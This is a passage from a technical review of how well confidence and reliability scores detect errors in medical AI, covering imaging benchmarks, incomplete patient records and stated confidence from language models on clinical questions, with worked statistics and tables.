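A score can do well overall and still fail to separate right from wrong predictions that share a label. In the vendor's test of the CT tool, 45 of 135 "bleeding" labels were wrong, compared with 10 of 865 "no bleeding" labels. Suppose a score is 67% for every "bleeding" label and 99% for every "no bleeding" label. This score is almost perfectly calibrated, and its error-detection AUROC is 0.86. Among the "no bleeding" labels, however, its AUROC is 0.5, because they all have the same score. The radiologist who sees "no bleeding" learns only that such labels are usually right.

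Testers should therefore compute the AUROC separately for each predicted label. The same problem can arise with patient groups. If the tool is often wrong about children and the score is simply lower for every child, the overall AUROC will look good, but the score won't help a paediatrician decide which scans to reread.

Small numbers limit these comparisons. If one scan in ten is from a child and the error rate is the same for everyone, a test of 1,000 scans will contain five or six errors in children, too few to show that the score works for them. The hospital should publish the number of errors in each group with the result. If a group has too few errors, the hospital should either pool cases with similar hospitals or treat the score as untested for that group.

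### Examining the errors with the highest scores

The last step requires a clinician who can interpret the images. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, built a tool that sorts a model's errors by confidence and shows the most confident ones, along with a map of which images the model treats as similar. On CT scans of lung nodules, they found malignant nodules with typical benign features and benign nodules that looked malignant. One skin lesion with a malignant reference label lay deep among the benign lesions on the map. They suggest that either the training data contained too few lesions of that type or the reference label was wrong.

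The hospital needs to know what caused the confident errors, because the remedies differ. If several involve thin bleeds along the inside of the skull, the hospital can tell radiologists not to rely on high scores when they suspect such a bleed. If the reference label is wrong, the tool was right, and the hospital should correct the label and recompute the measures.

Checking only the apparent errors would favour the tool, since corrections could only change labels from wrong to right. A second reader should also review a random sample of high-score labels counted as right.

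## What tests on medical images and patient records have found

Two benchmarks compared many reliability scores. Bernhardt and colleagues (2022) tested them on images similar to those used to train the models. Bungert and colleagues (2023) then tested scores on images that differed from the training images in hospital, quality or type of disease. In both benchmarks, softmax confidence did about as well as most of the more elaborate scores, but it missed many errors. Results were usually worse after a distribution shift, sometimes much worse.

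### Familiar images

Bernhardt and colleagues used six datasets: microscope images of colon tissue and of kidney cells, slices of abdominal CT, chest X-rays with possible pneumonia, breast ultrasound scans, and retinal photographs from people with diabetes. They compared softmax confidence with Monte Carlo dropout, the Laplace approximation, SWAG, ensembles of three networks, the trust score, ConfidNet, DOCTOR and DUQ. DOCTOR is a formula that uses the probabilities of all classes, and DUQ measures how far an image lies from the centre of each class.

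They report an error-detection AUROC above 0.75 on every dataset, which is clearly better than guessing but still leaves many errors undetected. If the scores of right and wrong predictions follow two bell curves of equal width, then at an AUROC of 0.75, a hospital that flags a fifth of the right predictions still misses 46% of the wrong ones. Bernhardt and colleagues found that the share of errors missed at this false-alarm rate remained very high on most datasets.

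Ensembles made the predictions more accurate, from 66.3% to 68.2% on kidney cells and from 83.8% to 85.3% on colon tissue. But they were not consistently better than softmax confidence at ranking the errors that remained. A hospital that uses an ensemble can therefore expect somewhat fewer errors, but no great improvement in identifying which predictions are likely to be wrong. Bernhardt and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other network designs, leaving out the three scores that required too much computation to retrain, and again no score consistently beat softmax confidence.

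The ultrasound test set contained only about 156 images, of which the basic network mislabelled about 40, so chance could easily hide a real difference between two scores. The retinal test set, with 42,670 images, could reveal much smaller differences. For the retinal photographs and chest X-rays, the researchers chose thresholds that wrongly labelled as positive a fifth of the validation images without the condition. The benchmark counts false positives together with missed disease, so it doesn't show how well a score finds missed disease alone.

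### New hospitals, damaged images and unfamiliar diseases

Bungert and colleagues created three kinds of distribution shift. They blurred, brightened, darkened or distorted images, or added noise to them. They trained models without the images from one hospital, collection or laboratory batch, then tested the models on those images. They also left certain types of disease out of the training data, such as skin lesions that resemble keratosis (a rough patch of skin), so that these types appeared only in the test.

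The table shows the AURC in percent (lower is better) for softmax confidence, softmax confidence averaged over repeated runs with dropout, ConfidNet, and the best of the nine scores in each row.

| Images and condition | Softmax | Dropout average | ConfidNet | Best of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, no shift | 15.3 | 14.9 | 15.1 | 14.4 |
| Chest X-rays, damaged | 18.6 | 17.9 | 18.5 | 17.9 |
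| Chest X-rays, other source | 23.1 | 22.1 | 22.8 | 22.1 |
| Skin lesions, no shift | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Skin lesions, damaged | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Skin lesions, other hospital | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Skin lesions, unfamiliar types | 49.3 | 49.3 | 51.1 | 45.5 |
| Lung nodules, no shift | 6.7 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| Lung nodules, damaged | 8.2 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 7.1 |
| Lung nodules, unfamiliar types | 12.1 | 11.5 | 15.7 | 11.5 |
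| Cell microscopy, no shift | 13.3 | 12.6 | 21.9 | 7.5 |
| Cell microscopy, damaged | 55.6 | 56.5 | 63.7 | 54.3 |
| Cell microscopy, other batches | 32.4 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 31.8 |

Averaging over dropout runs was the best method overall. It beat or equalled plain softmax confidence in 12 of the 13 conditions, but the difference was usually less than one percentage point. On skin lesions the two methods gave identical results in every condition, which suggests dropout had almost no effect on the skin-lesion network.

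The last column overstates how well the scores would work in practice, because a hospital has to choose one before it knows the result. One method, which combines dropout runs with training the network when to abstain, had the lowest AURC on familiar images in three of the four tasks. On chest X-rays and lung nodules, however, it did worse than softmax confidence after every kind of shift, so a hospital that chose it after a test on familiar images would have had the wrong score for unfamiliar ones.

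The best score could differ even between two shifts of the same kind. Dropout improved the results on brightened chest X-rays but worsened them on darkened ones. Another score was the best on skin images from a hospital in New York but fell behind on images from one in Barcelona. A score's good result at one new hospital is therefore weak evidence that it will do well at another.

### More errors or worse ranking?

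AURC depends on both the error rate and the ranking. An AURC value doesn't show how much each contributes, but it does limit what each can be. For an error rate e, AURC equals e if the ranking is random and e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e) if the ranking is perfect.

An AURC of 0.54% therefore means that at most about 10% of the labels on familiar skin lesions were wrong. At that error rate, AURC could reach only about 34% even if every wrong label ranked above every right one, so the rise to 49.3% on unfamiliar lesion types must come at least partly from lower accuracy. Unless the ranking was worse than random, at least 49% of the labels on unfamiliar types were wrong. If the error rate was close to 49%, the ranking must have been close to random.

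For chest X-rays, the limits are too wide to show whether the ranking got worse or the model made more errors. Suppose the model's error rate was 30% before the shift. AURC would rise from 15.3% to 23.1% if the error rate stayed at 30% and the ranking worsened from 0.41 to 0.72, on the scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is random. It would rise by the same amount if the ranking stayed at 0.41 and the error rate increased to about 42%. The hospital would need a better score in the first case and a better model in the second. Buyers should therefore ask for both accuracy and error-detection AUROC at each new site.

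The model and the score can fail together when an image looks like a typical example of the wrong class. Bungert and colleagues found that benign lesions of the unfamiliar types had the rough skin and irregular shapes of malignant lesions in the training data. The model apparently treated these features as signs of cancer. Softmax confidence depends on the same features, so it does not flag the error.

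Some apparent errors on chest X-rays may also reflect differences in labelling. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) notes that models often transfer badly between X-ray collections because both the images and the labels differ. If one hospital labels a faint shadow as pneumonia and another does not, a model trained at the first will make apparent errors at the second that no reliability score could be expected to detect.

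### What newer imaging studies add

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews earlier evaluations and concludes that more elaborate scores rarely outperform softmax confidence at detecting errors.

*Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring* (2025) seems to disagree with Bernhardt and colleagues. It scores each chest X-ray by how much the model's output changes when the image is altered slightly. In the images with the largest changes, the models detected a smaller share of the disease present, even though their confidence was high. The study compares detection rates between groups of images, whereas Bernhardt and colleagues measured how well each score separated right from wrong across all labels. A detection rate leaves out patients without disease, so sensitivity to small changes could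 help find missed disease without being a better score overall.

Distance from known examples has given mixed results. According to the 2026 review, scores based on such distances are better suited to finding unusual images than wrong labels. But *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (2026) reports promising results for segmentation, in which a model draws the outline of an organ or tumour. Its two scores use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a case lies from the average of a reference set in units of the usual variation:

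distance² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of features of the new case, μ is their average in the reference set, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and which ones vary together. A case with two unrelated features, one 3 standard deviations from its average and the other 4, has a distance of 5. One score uses radiomics features, measurements of properties such as shape and texture. The other takes its features from DINOv3, a foundation model (a large network trained for general use). DINOv3 processes the scan with the outline drawn on it, and the score gives more weight to the outlined region.

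The study tested both scores on MRI scans of the prostate and the hippocampus from several sites. They performed comparably to two established methods, one that compares the outlines drawn by an ensemble and one that aligns reference scans with the new scan. The new scores require neither an ensemble nor access to the primary model, so a hospital could use them with a closed product if it had a set of scans with trusted outlines.

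Distance probably works better here because the score depends on the model's answer as well as the scan. If the model outlines only half of a prostate, the shape measurements change, whereas a wrong "no bleeding" label doesn't change anything measured from the image.

The study also ranked cases separately within each hospital, so a score could not perform well merely by being lower at hospitals where the model often fails.

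A lower average error can also hide rare large errors. *A Unified Model for Highly Accurate ECG-Free Dynamic Coronary Roadmapping* (Islam, Piat and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for procedures that open narrowed heart arteries. The arteries are hard to see on live X-ray without contrast dye, so the system overlays a map from an earlier recording made with dye. It must find the frame in that recording that shows the same moment of the heartbeat as the live image. The system counts votes from several comparisons to choose the frame, and the reliability score is the winning frame's share of the votes.

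On 1,404 frames from 79 test recordings, higher scores went with smaller errors. For scores between 0.4 and 0.8, the average error was below one frame, but some matches were still wrong by as many as five frames, about a third of a heartbeat. When Islam and colleagues removed the frames with the lowest scores, the average error fell steadily, but most of the largest errors disappeared only once more than about 60% of the frames were gone. They conclude that the score is particularly effective against the worst errors, but a cardiologist who used it to avoid those errors would have to do without the map most of the time.

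### MedJev and the most confident 14%

In *MedJev*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) adapted Qwen3.5-4B, a general model for images and text, to answer multiple-choice questions about medical images. The adapted model assigns a probability to each possible answer without writing any text. It answered 62.3% of 36,286 test questions correctly. Among the 14.4% of questions on which it was most confident, it answered 92.7% correctly.

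The most confident group contains about 5,200 questions, and the model answered about 380 of them wrongly. That is less than 3% of its nearly 13,700 errors. But if the model were used only for this group, a clinician would have to deal with the other 31,000 questions without it.

Part of such an improvement could come from combining four collections of different difficulty in one test. MedJev answered correctly for 94% of the children's chest X-rays but only 52% of the cases with several images. But selecting the easiest collections first would give an accuracy of only about 68% when the same share of cases is answered, so MedJev's confidence must also separate right from wrong answers within at least one collection.

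That collection is probably PMC-VQA, which supplied 92% of the questions. Its questions are about figures from biomedical papers, and one might ask which bones a scan shows. The result is weak evidence of how the confidence would perform on a hospital's own scans, particularly as Zhang and colleagues trained the model on questions from the same four collections and did not test the confidence under distribution shift. Training and testing on the same collections may be why the result looks so much better than those of Bungert and colleagues. Another reason is that Zhang and colleagues report accuracy when the model answers only a very small share of the questions, whereas AURC averages over all shares. They also did not compare MedJev's confidence with any other score.

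Zhang and colleagues also shuffled the order of the possible answers. On PMC-VQA, 9.4% of the right answers became wrong, but almost as many wrong answers became right, so accuracy fell only from 61.7% to about 60.3%. On the cases with several images, 13.1% of the right answers became wrong, while on the children's X-rays none did. A hospital could run the same check and flag any answer that changes with the order of the options.

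### Patient records with missing information

Health records are often incomplete, and the gaps give developers more possible warning signs that a prediction may be wrong. In *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records*, Bi, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether combining warning signs improves the reliability score. Their models classified 3,434 participants in a Canadian research network as healthy, having Parkinson's disease, or having an atypical condition. The atypical group included atypical forms of parkinsonism and some other neurological conditions. Half the participants were missing at least 76% of their entries.

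The combined score used six signals:

- the entropy of the predicted probabilities
- the gap between the two most probable diagnoses
- disagreement between models
- the amount of missing information
- how closely the prediction resembled one based only on which entries were blank
- how much the prediction depended on assumptions about the blanks

Bi and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to estimate the probability of error from these signals. They compared it with a single confidence measure, which they chose using only the training data.

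The comparison covered predictions for which a conformal method had narrowed the list of diagnoses to one. The combined score had an AURC of 0.0096, compared with 0.0084 for simple confidence (lower is better). The 95% interval for the difference was 0.0003 to 0.0024, and the combined score was better in only 3 of 15 test splits. However, the combined score's error probabilities had a better Brier score, so a hospital that tested only the probabilities would have chosen the method that was worse for deciding which records to review.

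The six signals may be worth testing again. Bi and colleagues trained the combined score to predict errors in the model's most probable diagnosis but tested it on the single diagnosis left on the list, which was different in 8.3% of cases. A score trained to predict errors in that single diagnosis might do better.

The choice among simple measures hardly mattered when they ranked the most probable diagnosis for every record. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) was 0.0270 for the highest probability, 0.0273 for the gap between the two highest probabilities and 0.0278 for entropy.

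Developers can test whether an extra signal improves a reliability score by fitting the score with and without it and comparing both versions on the same predictions. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) uses this design. The first version combines the model's confidence with its stability when the image changes, and the second adds a measure from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the image that influenced the prediction. A vendor who sells a combined score should be able to show such a comparison.

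Simple confidence has also helped identify more reliable predictions from hospital records. *Deployment and validation of the CLL treatment infection model* tested a model for patients with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a blood cancer, after connecting it to a working hospital record system. The paper measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when predicted and actual labels always match and about 0 when predictions are no better than chance. On a benchmark of 1,099 patients, the coefficient was 0.289 for all predictions and 0.500 for high-confidence predictions.

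Only 25% of predictions in that benchmark had high confidence, but the share was 83% among 31 patients whose records contained two key markers of the disease. Low confidence may therefore often have meant that information was missing, which staff can sometimes correct by ordering a test. The published 95% interval of 0.499 to 0.501 is far too narrow for a correlation measured on 1,099 people, which normally has a margin of about 0.05. The improvement from selecting confident predictions is therefore less certain than that interval suggests.

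### Disagreement between good models, and unfamiliar patients

The ovarian tumour and heart attack studies described at the start showed that models with similar average performance can assign very different risks to the same patient. Bi and colleagues studied what happens when a system shows such disagreement to the clinician. They analysed each record 21 times, using different models and assumptions about the missing entries, and listed every diagnosis that was plausible in at least one analysis.

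The lists contained an average of 1.9 diagnoses in the fifth of records with the least disagreement and 2.6 in the fifth with the most. In the latter group, 56% of the lists included all three possible diagnoses. A list of all three reflects the disagreement but doesn't help the clinician choose between diagnoses.

Density checks on intensive care and multiple sclerosis records showed that patients who differ from the training data are harder to detect. Missing entries are another difficulty because they can depend on the diagnosis. In the Canadian data, the typical healthy participant had 92% of entries blank, compared with 72% for people with Parkinson's disease, and none of the most complete records belonged to healthy participants. A score that penalizes incomplete records would therefore be lower for healthy people as a group, whether or not the model was wrong about them.

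### Whether a score works equally well for every group

The results of the Canadian study differ greatly between diagnoses, which the overall figures don't show. The model's most probable diagnosis was right for 89.3% of records, but labelling everyone as having Parkinson's disease would have been right for 83.1%. The next table shows how often the output included the recorded diagnosis.

| Output | Parkinson's disease | Atypical conditions | Healthy | Diagnoses per list |
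|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable diagnosis | 98.6% | 10.3% | 57.2% | 1.00 |
| List from the same model | 93.1% | 98.1% | 93.3% | 1.85 |
| Shorter list from 21 analyses | 89.9% | 96.7% | 88.9% | 1.81 |

The lists included the correct diagnosis for atypical patients, which the single diagnosis almost always missed. This was partly because the lists rarely ruled "atypical" out. In the broadest version, which kept every diagnosis from any of the 21 analyses, every atypical patient's list contained "atypical", but so did 97.5% of all lists.

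Among the shorter lists, those that contained only "atypical" were wrong in 180 of 298 cases (60%), although a clinician might take a list with one diagnosis as a sign of high reliability. The conformal method was designed to include the right diagnosis for 95% of atypical patients, not to make the "atypical" label right 95% of the time. Only 5% of participants were atypical, so mislabeling even a small share of the others could produce more wrong "atypical" labels than right ones.

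An average can also hide poor results for people with little information on record. One version of the lists included the right answer for 90.7% of healthy records overall, just above its target of 90%, but for only 81.0% in the group with the most missing information.

Withholding predictions with low scores can widen the gap in error rates between patient groups while reducing the overall error rate. Suppose the CT tool is wrong about 45 of 900 adults (5%) and 15 of 100 children (15%). The hospital withholds 200 predictions for adults, including 30 of the errors. It withholds only 10 predictions for children, including one error, because the tool's wrong predictions for children usually get high scores. This lowers the error rate from 6.0% to 3.7% overall and to 2.1% for adults, but raises it to 15.6% for children. Neither Bernhardt and colleagues nor Bungert and colleagues compared patient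 groups, so their benchmarks do not show how often this happens.

MED3pa can help a hospital look for such groups. It first estimates confidence for each patient. It then uses a decision tree, a series of simple questions about patient characteristics, to divide patients into profiles such as "over 80 with poor kidney function" and estimate confidence for each profile. A third estimate combines the two. The hospital can then plot the model's performance against the share of patients who receive a prediction, and see which profiles stop receiving predictions first as that share falls.

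The MED3pa study used one simulated, two public and one private dataset. According to the summary listed by Mila, keeping only the 93% most confident predictions raised the c-statistic by 5.1% and sensitivity, the share of patients with the outcome whom the model detects, by 14.3%.

Withholding predictions can raise a model's sensitivity without the model detecting more patients. Suppose it detects 56 of 80 deaths, a sensitivity of 70%, and the hospital withholds its predictions for 10 of the 24 deaths it missed. Sensitivity becomes 56 out of 70, or 80%, a relative rise of 14.3%, but the model still detects the same 56 deaths. The ten patients whose predictions were withheld benefit only if a clinician reviews their cases and recognises the risk. If most of the withheld cases belong to one patient profile, patients with that profile receive little help from the model, and the overall figures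 would not show this.

The follow-up study, which introduced the artificial changes described earlier, uses a second method, Detectron, to investigate why confidence is low in a profile. Detectron tests whether the patients in that profile differ from the training data in a way that worsens the model's predictions. If they do, training on more patients like them may fix the problem. If Detectron finds no such difference, the model may be bad at predicting for this kind of patient, or the profile may have too few patients for the test to detect a real difference.

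## Confidence reported by language models on clinical questions

The models in the last section's benchmarks mostly chose from a short list of labels. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, writes its answer as text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A doctor can describe a patient with a sudden severe headache and ask for the likely diagnosis and a confidence level. The reply might be "subarachnoid haemorrhage, 90%". The model generates the 90% in the same way as the diagnosis, so the percentage may not match how often such answers are right.

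### Four ways to get a score

The easiest way to get a language model's confidence is to ask for a percentage, called stated confidence. Testers need rules for replies that don't follow the requested format. *Separating Capability from Confidence*, a 2026 paper on models that answer questions about medical images, accepts only a single whole number from 0 to 100. It replaces anything else with a confidence of 0.5 and reports how often the models followed the format. A hospital that dropped the unreadable replies instead might also drop many of the wrong answers.

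Another method uses token probabilities. Before writing each token, the model computes a softmax probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability of the chosen letter. MedJev's confidence, described in the last section, is a score of this kind. Free text is harder to score because an answer's probability tends to fall as it gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a two-token answer has a probability of 0.81 and a 20-token answer has 0.12, though the longer answer may be just as reliable. Token probabilities can also be misleading when a model writes out its reasoning first. Once the model's reasoning reaches a diagnosis, the probability of repeating it in the final answer is close to 1, even if the diagnosis is wrong.

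A user can also ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. Semantic entropy does this by meaning instead of wording. The user groups the answers that mean the same thing, works out the share p of answers in each group, and computes

semantic entropy = −(sum of p × log₂ p over all groups)

Suppose a model answers a question about each of two patients ten times.

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 |
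|---|---|---|
| Ten answers | 4 "subarachnoid haemorrhage", 3 "SAH", 2 "migraine", 1 "bleeding in the subarachnoid space" | 4 "subarachnoid haemorrhage", 3 "migraine", 2 "cluster headache", 1 "meningitis" |
| Entropy of the wordings | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| Sizes of the groups by meaning | 8 and 2 | 4, 3, 2 and 1 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 | 1.85 |

The wordings vary equally for both patients, but the diagnosis is much less settled for patient 2. Another language model usually groups the answers, and it might mistakenly treat "brain bleed" and "subarachnoid haemorrhage" as the same answer when the difference would change the treatment. If all ten answers give the same wrong diagnosis, semantic entropy is 0 and the error goes undetected.

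Finally, developers can train a model to give better confidence figures or to withhold answers that are likely to be wrong. Users of a closed service can't do this unless the provider lets them train the model on their own data.

| Method | Chat window of a closed service | Programming interface of a closed service | Own copy of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
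| Token probabilities | No | Only if the provider returns them | Yes |
| Answer agreement, semantic entropy | Yes, by opening a new chat each time | Yes | Yes |
| Training | No | Only if the provider offers it | Yes |

### Stated confidence after a brain haemorrhage

Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, tested a language model's stated confidence using data from 216 consecutive patients in a Turkish intensive care unit. In the days after an aneurysm bursts, some patients lose the blood supply to part of the brain, a complication called delayed cerebral ischaemia. The researchers gave GPT-5.5 Thinking each patient's data from day 1, then from days 1 and 3, then from days 1, 3 and 5, in a new ChatGPT conversation each time. The model returned a risk category, a probability of the complication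 and its confidence in that estimate. A panel that had not seen the predictions found that 60 patients had the complication and 141 did not, and could not classify the other 15.

Mean confidence was 74.0 to 74.6 for correct predictions and 73.0 to 73.1 for incorrect ones. The AUROC for detecting errors from these values also depends on their spread. If both groups were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, a gap of 1.5 points would give an AUROC of about 0.58, and a wider spread would bring it closer to 0.5.

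About a quarter of the predictions with a confidence of 75% or more were wrong. That is roughly the error rate that a confidence of 75% implies, so the stated confidence wasn't badly calibrated for this group as a whole. It failed mainly at error ranking. High-confidence predictions were wrong less often than the others, but a doctor could not use the percentage to pick out the wrong ones.

The stated probability of the complication was more informative than the stated confidence. Its c-statistic was between 0.70 and 0.75, about the same as for two experienced specialists. Its Brier score was between 0.183 and 0.189, compared with 0.210 if every patient were given the average risk of 29.9%. Clinicians may therefore do better to ignore the stated confidence and look at how far the stated risk is from their threshold for acting, although Ay and colleagues did not test this.

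They repeated the questions for 20 patients, to get three answers for each patient at each stage. The risk category hardly ever changed (a kappa of 0.887, where 1 is perfect agreement). On a similar scale, agreement was 0.968 for the probability but only 0.527 for the stated confidence, so the confidence was less repeatable than the estimate it was supposed to qualify. Agreement between answers would not have helped much as a reliability score either, because the risk category was nearly always the same and most predictions would have had the highest score whether they were right or wrong.

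The model also gave less false reassurance than the specialists. It labelled 7 of the 60 patients with the complication "low risk" on day 1 data, and only 2 on the full data. One specialist gave that label to 7 to 9 of them, depending on the stage, and the other to 10 to 14. But the model used "low risk" in only 22% of its assessments, compared with about 40% for the specialists, and also gave the label less often to patients without the complication. It missed fewer patients because it used the label less, and it was no better at distinguishing patients with the complication from those without it.

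*Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* also found high confidence in wrong answers, in a set of 12,000 answers to patients' questions about 200 radiology reports. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its confidence at least 8 out of 10 on 61.5% of its most dangerous errors, GPT-4o mini on 93.8% and Grok on 100%. These are older models. To know whether the ratings had any value, one would also need the same percentages for correct answers.

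### RadLE 2.0

RadLE 2.0 (2026) tests whether models that interpret medical images can recognise when to leave a diagnosis to a radiologist. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India gave 200 radiology cases to 16 models and a panel of radiologists. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know". According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a high-confidence answer earns full points if it is correct and loses the same number if it is wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

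A model that answered every case with the highest confidence would need to be right 69% of the time to score 758 and 75% of the time to score 988.7. A less accurate model could reach the same totals by withholding answers that would have been wrong. The total therefore depends on both accuracy and the quality of the confidence ratings, much as AURC does.

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of any model, nearly equal to the radiologists', yet it scored at least 230 points less than they did. Most of that gap must come from how it assigned its confidence. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 ranked first on a separate index of how well models hand over uncertain cases. Open-weight models and models specialised in medicine did worst. They attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. The CRASH Lab believes several models would have scored much better if they had withheld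 more answers.

If lower confidence levels also have equal gains and losses, the scoring rule gives a model no incentive to use them. An answer with a 60% chance of being right gains an average of 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2 times the points at stake, so the highest confidence level scores best. The same holds for any chance above 50%, and below 50% "I don't know" scores best. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) recommends also reporting a strictly proper scoring rule, which gives the best average result only to a model that states its true chance of being right. The Brier score is one such rule. The paper also recommends reporting the share of withheld answers beside every accuracy figure, because 85% accuracy means something different when a model withholds 5% of its answers than when it withholds 40%.

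Equal gains and losses also imply that a wrong diagnosis does as much harm as a right one does good. Most radiologists would set a much heavier penalty for a missed brain bleed.

The ranking is likely to change quickly. In the first version, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), radiologists were right in 83% of cases and the best model in about 30%. The Decoder reports that Gemini 3 Pro overtook trainee radiologists within three months. More accurate models don't necessarily report more reliable confidence. Grok 4.5 gets more answers right than its predecessor but also gives significantly more false answers, because it is more confident when it is wrong. The CRASH Lab plans to add new models continually and has announced a full publication.

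### Training a model to report or withhold

Some developers have improved stated confidence by training the model on it directly. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a reward for each of its outputs. The model drafts radiology reports and rates its confidence in them, and the reward depends on how well the rating matches their factual accuracy. The table shows factual precision, the proportion of the content that was correct, at three confidence levels.

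| Confidence | Outputs before training | Precision before | Outputs after training | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 6,081 | 0.426 | 4,634 | 0.471 |
| 8 or more | 5,128 | 0.447 | 2,106 | 0.560 |
| 10 | 1,379 | 0.447 | 53 | 0.642 |

Before training, outputs rated 10 were no more accurate than those rated 8 or more. After training, precision rose clearly with confidence, so training did more than make the model cautious. But the trained model gave only 53 outputs a rating of 10, and over a third of their content was wrong. A radiologist could use the ratings to decide what to check first, but would still need to check the rest.

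*Just how sure are you?* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence when answering multiple-choice questions about medical images. When answers with a stated confidence below 6 are withheld, the model gives fewer wrong recommendations per 100 patients than untrained models, which answer almost regardless of difficulty. The paper also plots the share of errors that fall below each threshold. Buyers also need the share of correct answers below the same threshold, because withholding every answer would also withhold every error.

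The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes similar training for a general-purpose model, which learned to answer factual questions only when it was likely to be right. Confident errors became rarer during training, while accuracy on questions the developers had classed as known stayed about the same. The report gives accuracy, wrong answers and withheld answers separately, because a model that withholds too many answers can still score well on a single index.

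Hospitals still need their own labelled cases to choose a confidence threshold. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) compares several confidence measures on three sets of medical image questions, using the same test questions for every model. One of its strategies accepts any answer with a confidence of at least 0.8 and uses no local labels. The models' average accuracy ranged from 40% on a set of pathology questions to 61% on another set, so a hospital that follows this strategy is relying heavily on answers with a confidence of 0.8 being correct about 80% of the time.

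### BODHI

BODHI is a set of prompts that aims to make language models humbler without retraining them, so it works with closed services. The Brighter Side's *MIT researchers look to create a more ‘humble’ AI* describes two steps. The model first classifies the task, estimates its own uncertainty, lists missing information and drafts one or two clarifying questions. It then writes the reply for the clinician in one of four styles, chosen according to its confidence and the complexity of the case. For a simple case with high confidence, the style is "proceed and monitor". For a complex case with low confidence, the reply refers the clinician to a human expert.

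In *An Engineering Framework for Curiosity Driven and Humble AI in Clinical Decision Support* (2026), Arslan and colleagues tested BODHI on 200 cases from HealthBench Hard, a collection of difficult health conversations graded against a list of criteria.

| | GPT-4.1-mini, alone | With BODHI | GPT-4o-mini, alone | With BODHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with clarifying questions | 7.8% | 97.3% | 0.0% | 73.5% |
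| Overall quality score | 2.5% | 19.1% | 0.0% | 2.2% |

Hedging also increased sharply in GPT-4.1-mini, and the communication score fell by about 12 percentage points in both models. The abstract reports very large effect sizes, including a Cohen's d (a difference divided by a standard deviation) above 16 for clarifying questions. A rise from 7.8% to 97.3% gives a d of only about 4 using the variation between cases. The larger figure probably uses the variation between five repeated runs, so it mainly reflects how consistent the prompts' effect is from run to run.

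None of these results shows that the model was less confident when it was wrong. Clarifying questions appeared in 97% of replies, so a doctor can't use them to tell which replies to distrust. Even if half the replies were right and every reply without a question was among them, using the questions to detect errors would give an AUROC of only 0.53. The higher quality score suggests that the questions may be useful in themselves, but HealthBench rewards asking for context and hedging, and the prompts request both. The published evidence shows that BODHI makes the wording more cautious, but its effect on the link between confidence and correctness is unknown.

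That link was part of the plan, since an earlier design paper, *Beyond overconfidence*, lists telling high-confidence predictions from uncertain ones among the framework's aims. The team's website, Critical Data's *BODHI Framework*, marks the humility component as "validated" but calls the results preliminary. The first step already produces an uncertainty estimate for every case, so the team could test whether answers with lower uncertainty are more often right. They may be able to do this soon, since MIT News' *How to create “humble” AI* reports that they plan to introduce the framework to clinicians at a Boston-area hospital group.

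### CURA

*CURA* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) changes the model instead of the prompt, so it requires access to the model's weights. The researchers use it with language models that read a clinical note and output a risk, such as the risk of death within seven days of discharge. They first train the language model on the notes, then freeze it and train several small classifiers on its embeddings. The predicted risk is the average of the classifiers' outputs.

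The training adds two penalties to the usual one for inaccurate risks. One applies to individual patients. If a is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, and u is the entropy of the predicted risk, the penalty is

−(1 − a) × ln u − a × ln(1 − u)

For a predicted risk of death of 5%, u is 0.29. The penalty is 0.38 if the patient survives and 1.20 if she dies, so a confident mistake receives about three times the penalty of an equally confident correct prediction. The other penalty pulls each predicted risk towards the event rate among the most similar training patients, more strongly when those patients had mixed outcomes.

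Wang and colleagues tested CURA on five tasks with notes from MIMIC-IV, a database from one American hospital. With the language model BioGPT, CURA had a better Brier score and AURC on all five tasks than deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, or the same classifiers without the penalties. The table shows three of the tasks. Its fifth column gives the Brier score for assigning every patient the average risk.

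| Outcome | Share of patients | Brier score without penalties | Brier score with CURA | Brier score for the average risk | AURC without penalties | AURC with CURA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 7 days | 0.88% | 0.032 | 0.015 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| Death within 30 days | 2.87% | 0.064 | 0.038 | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.009 |
| Discharge within 12 hours | 0.74% | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.006 |

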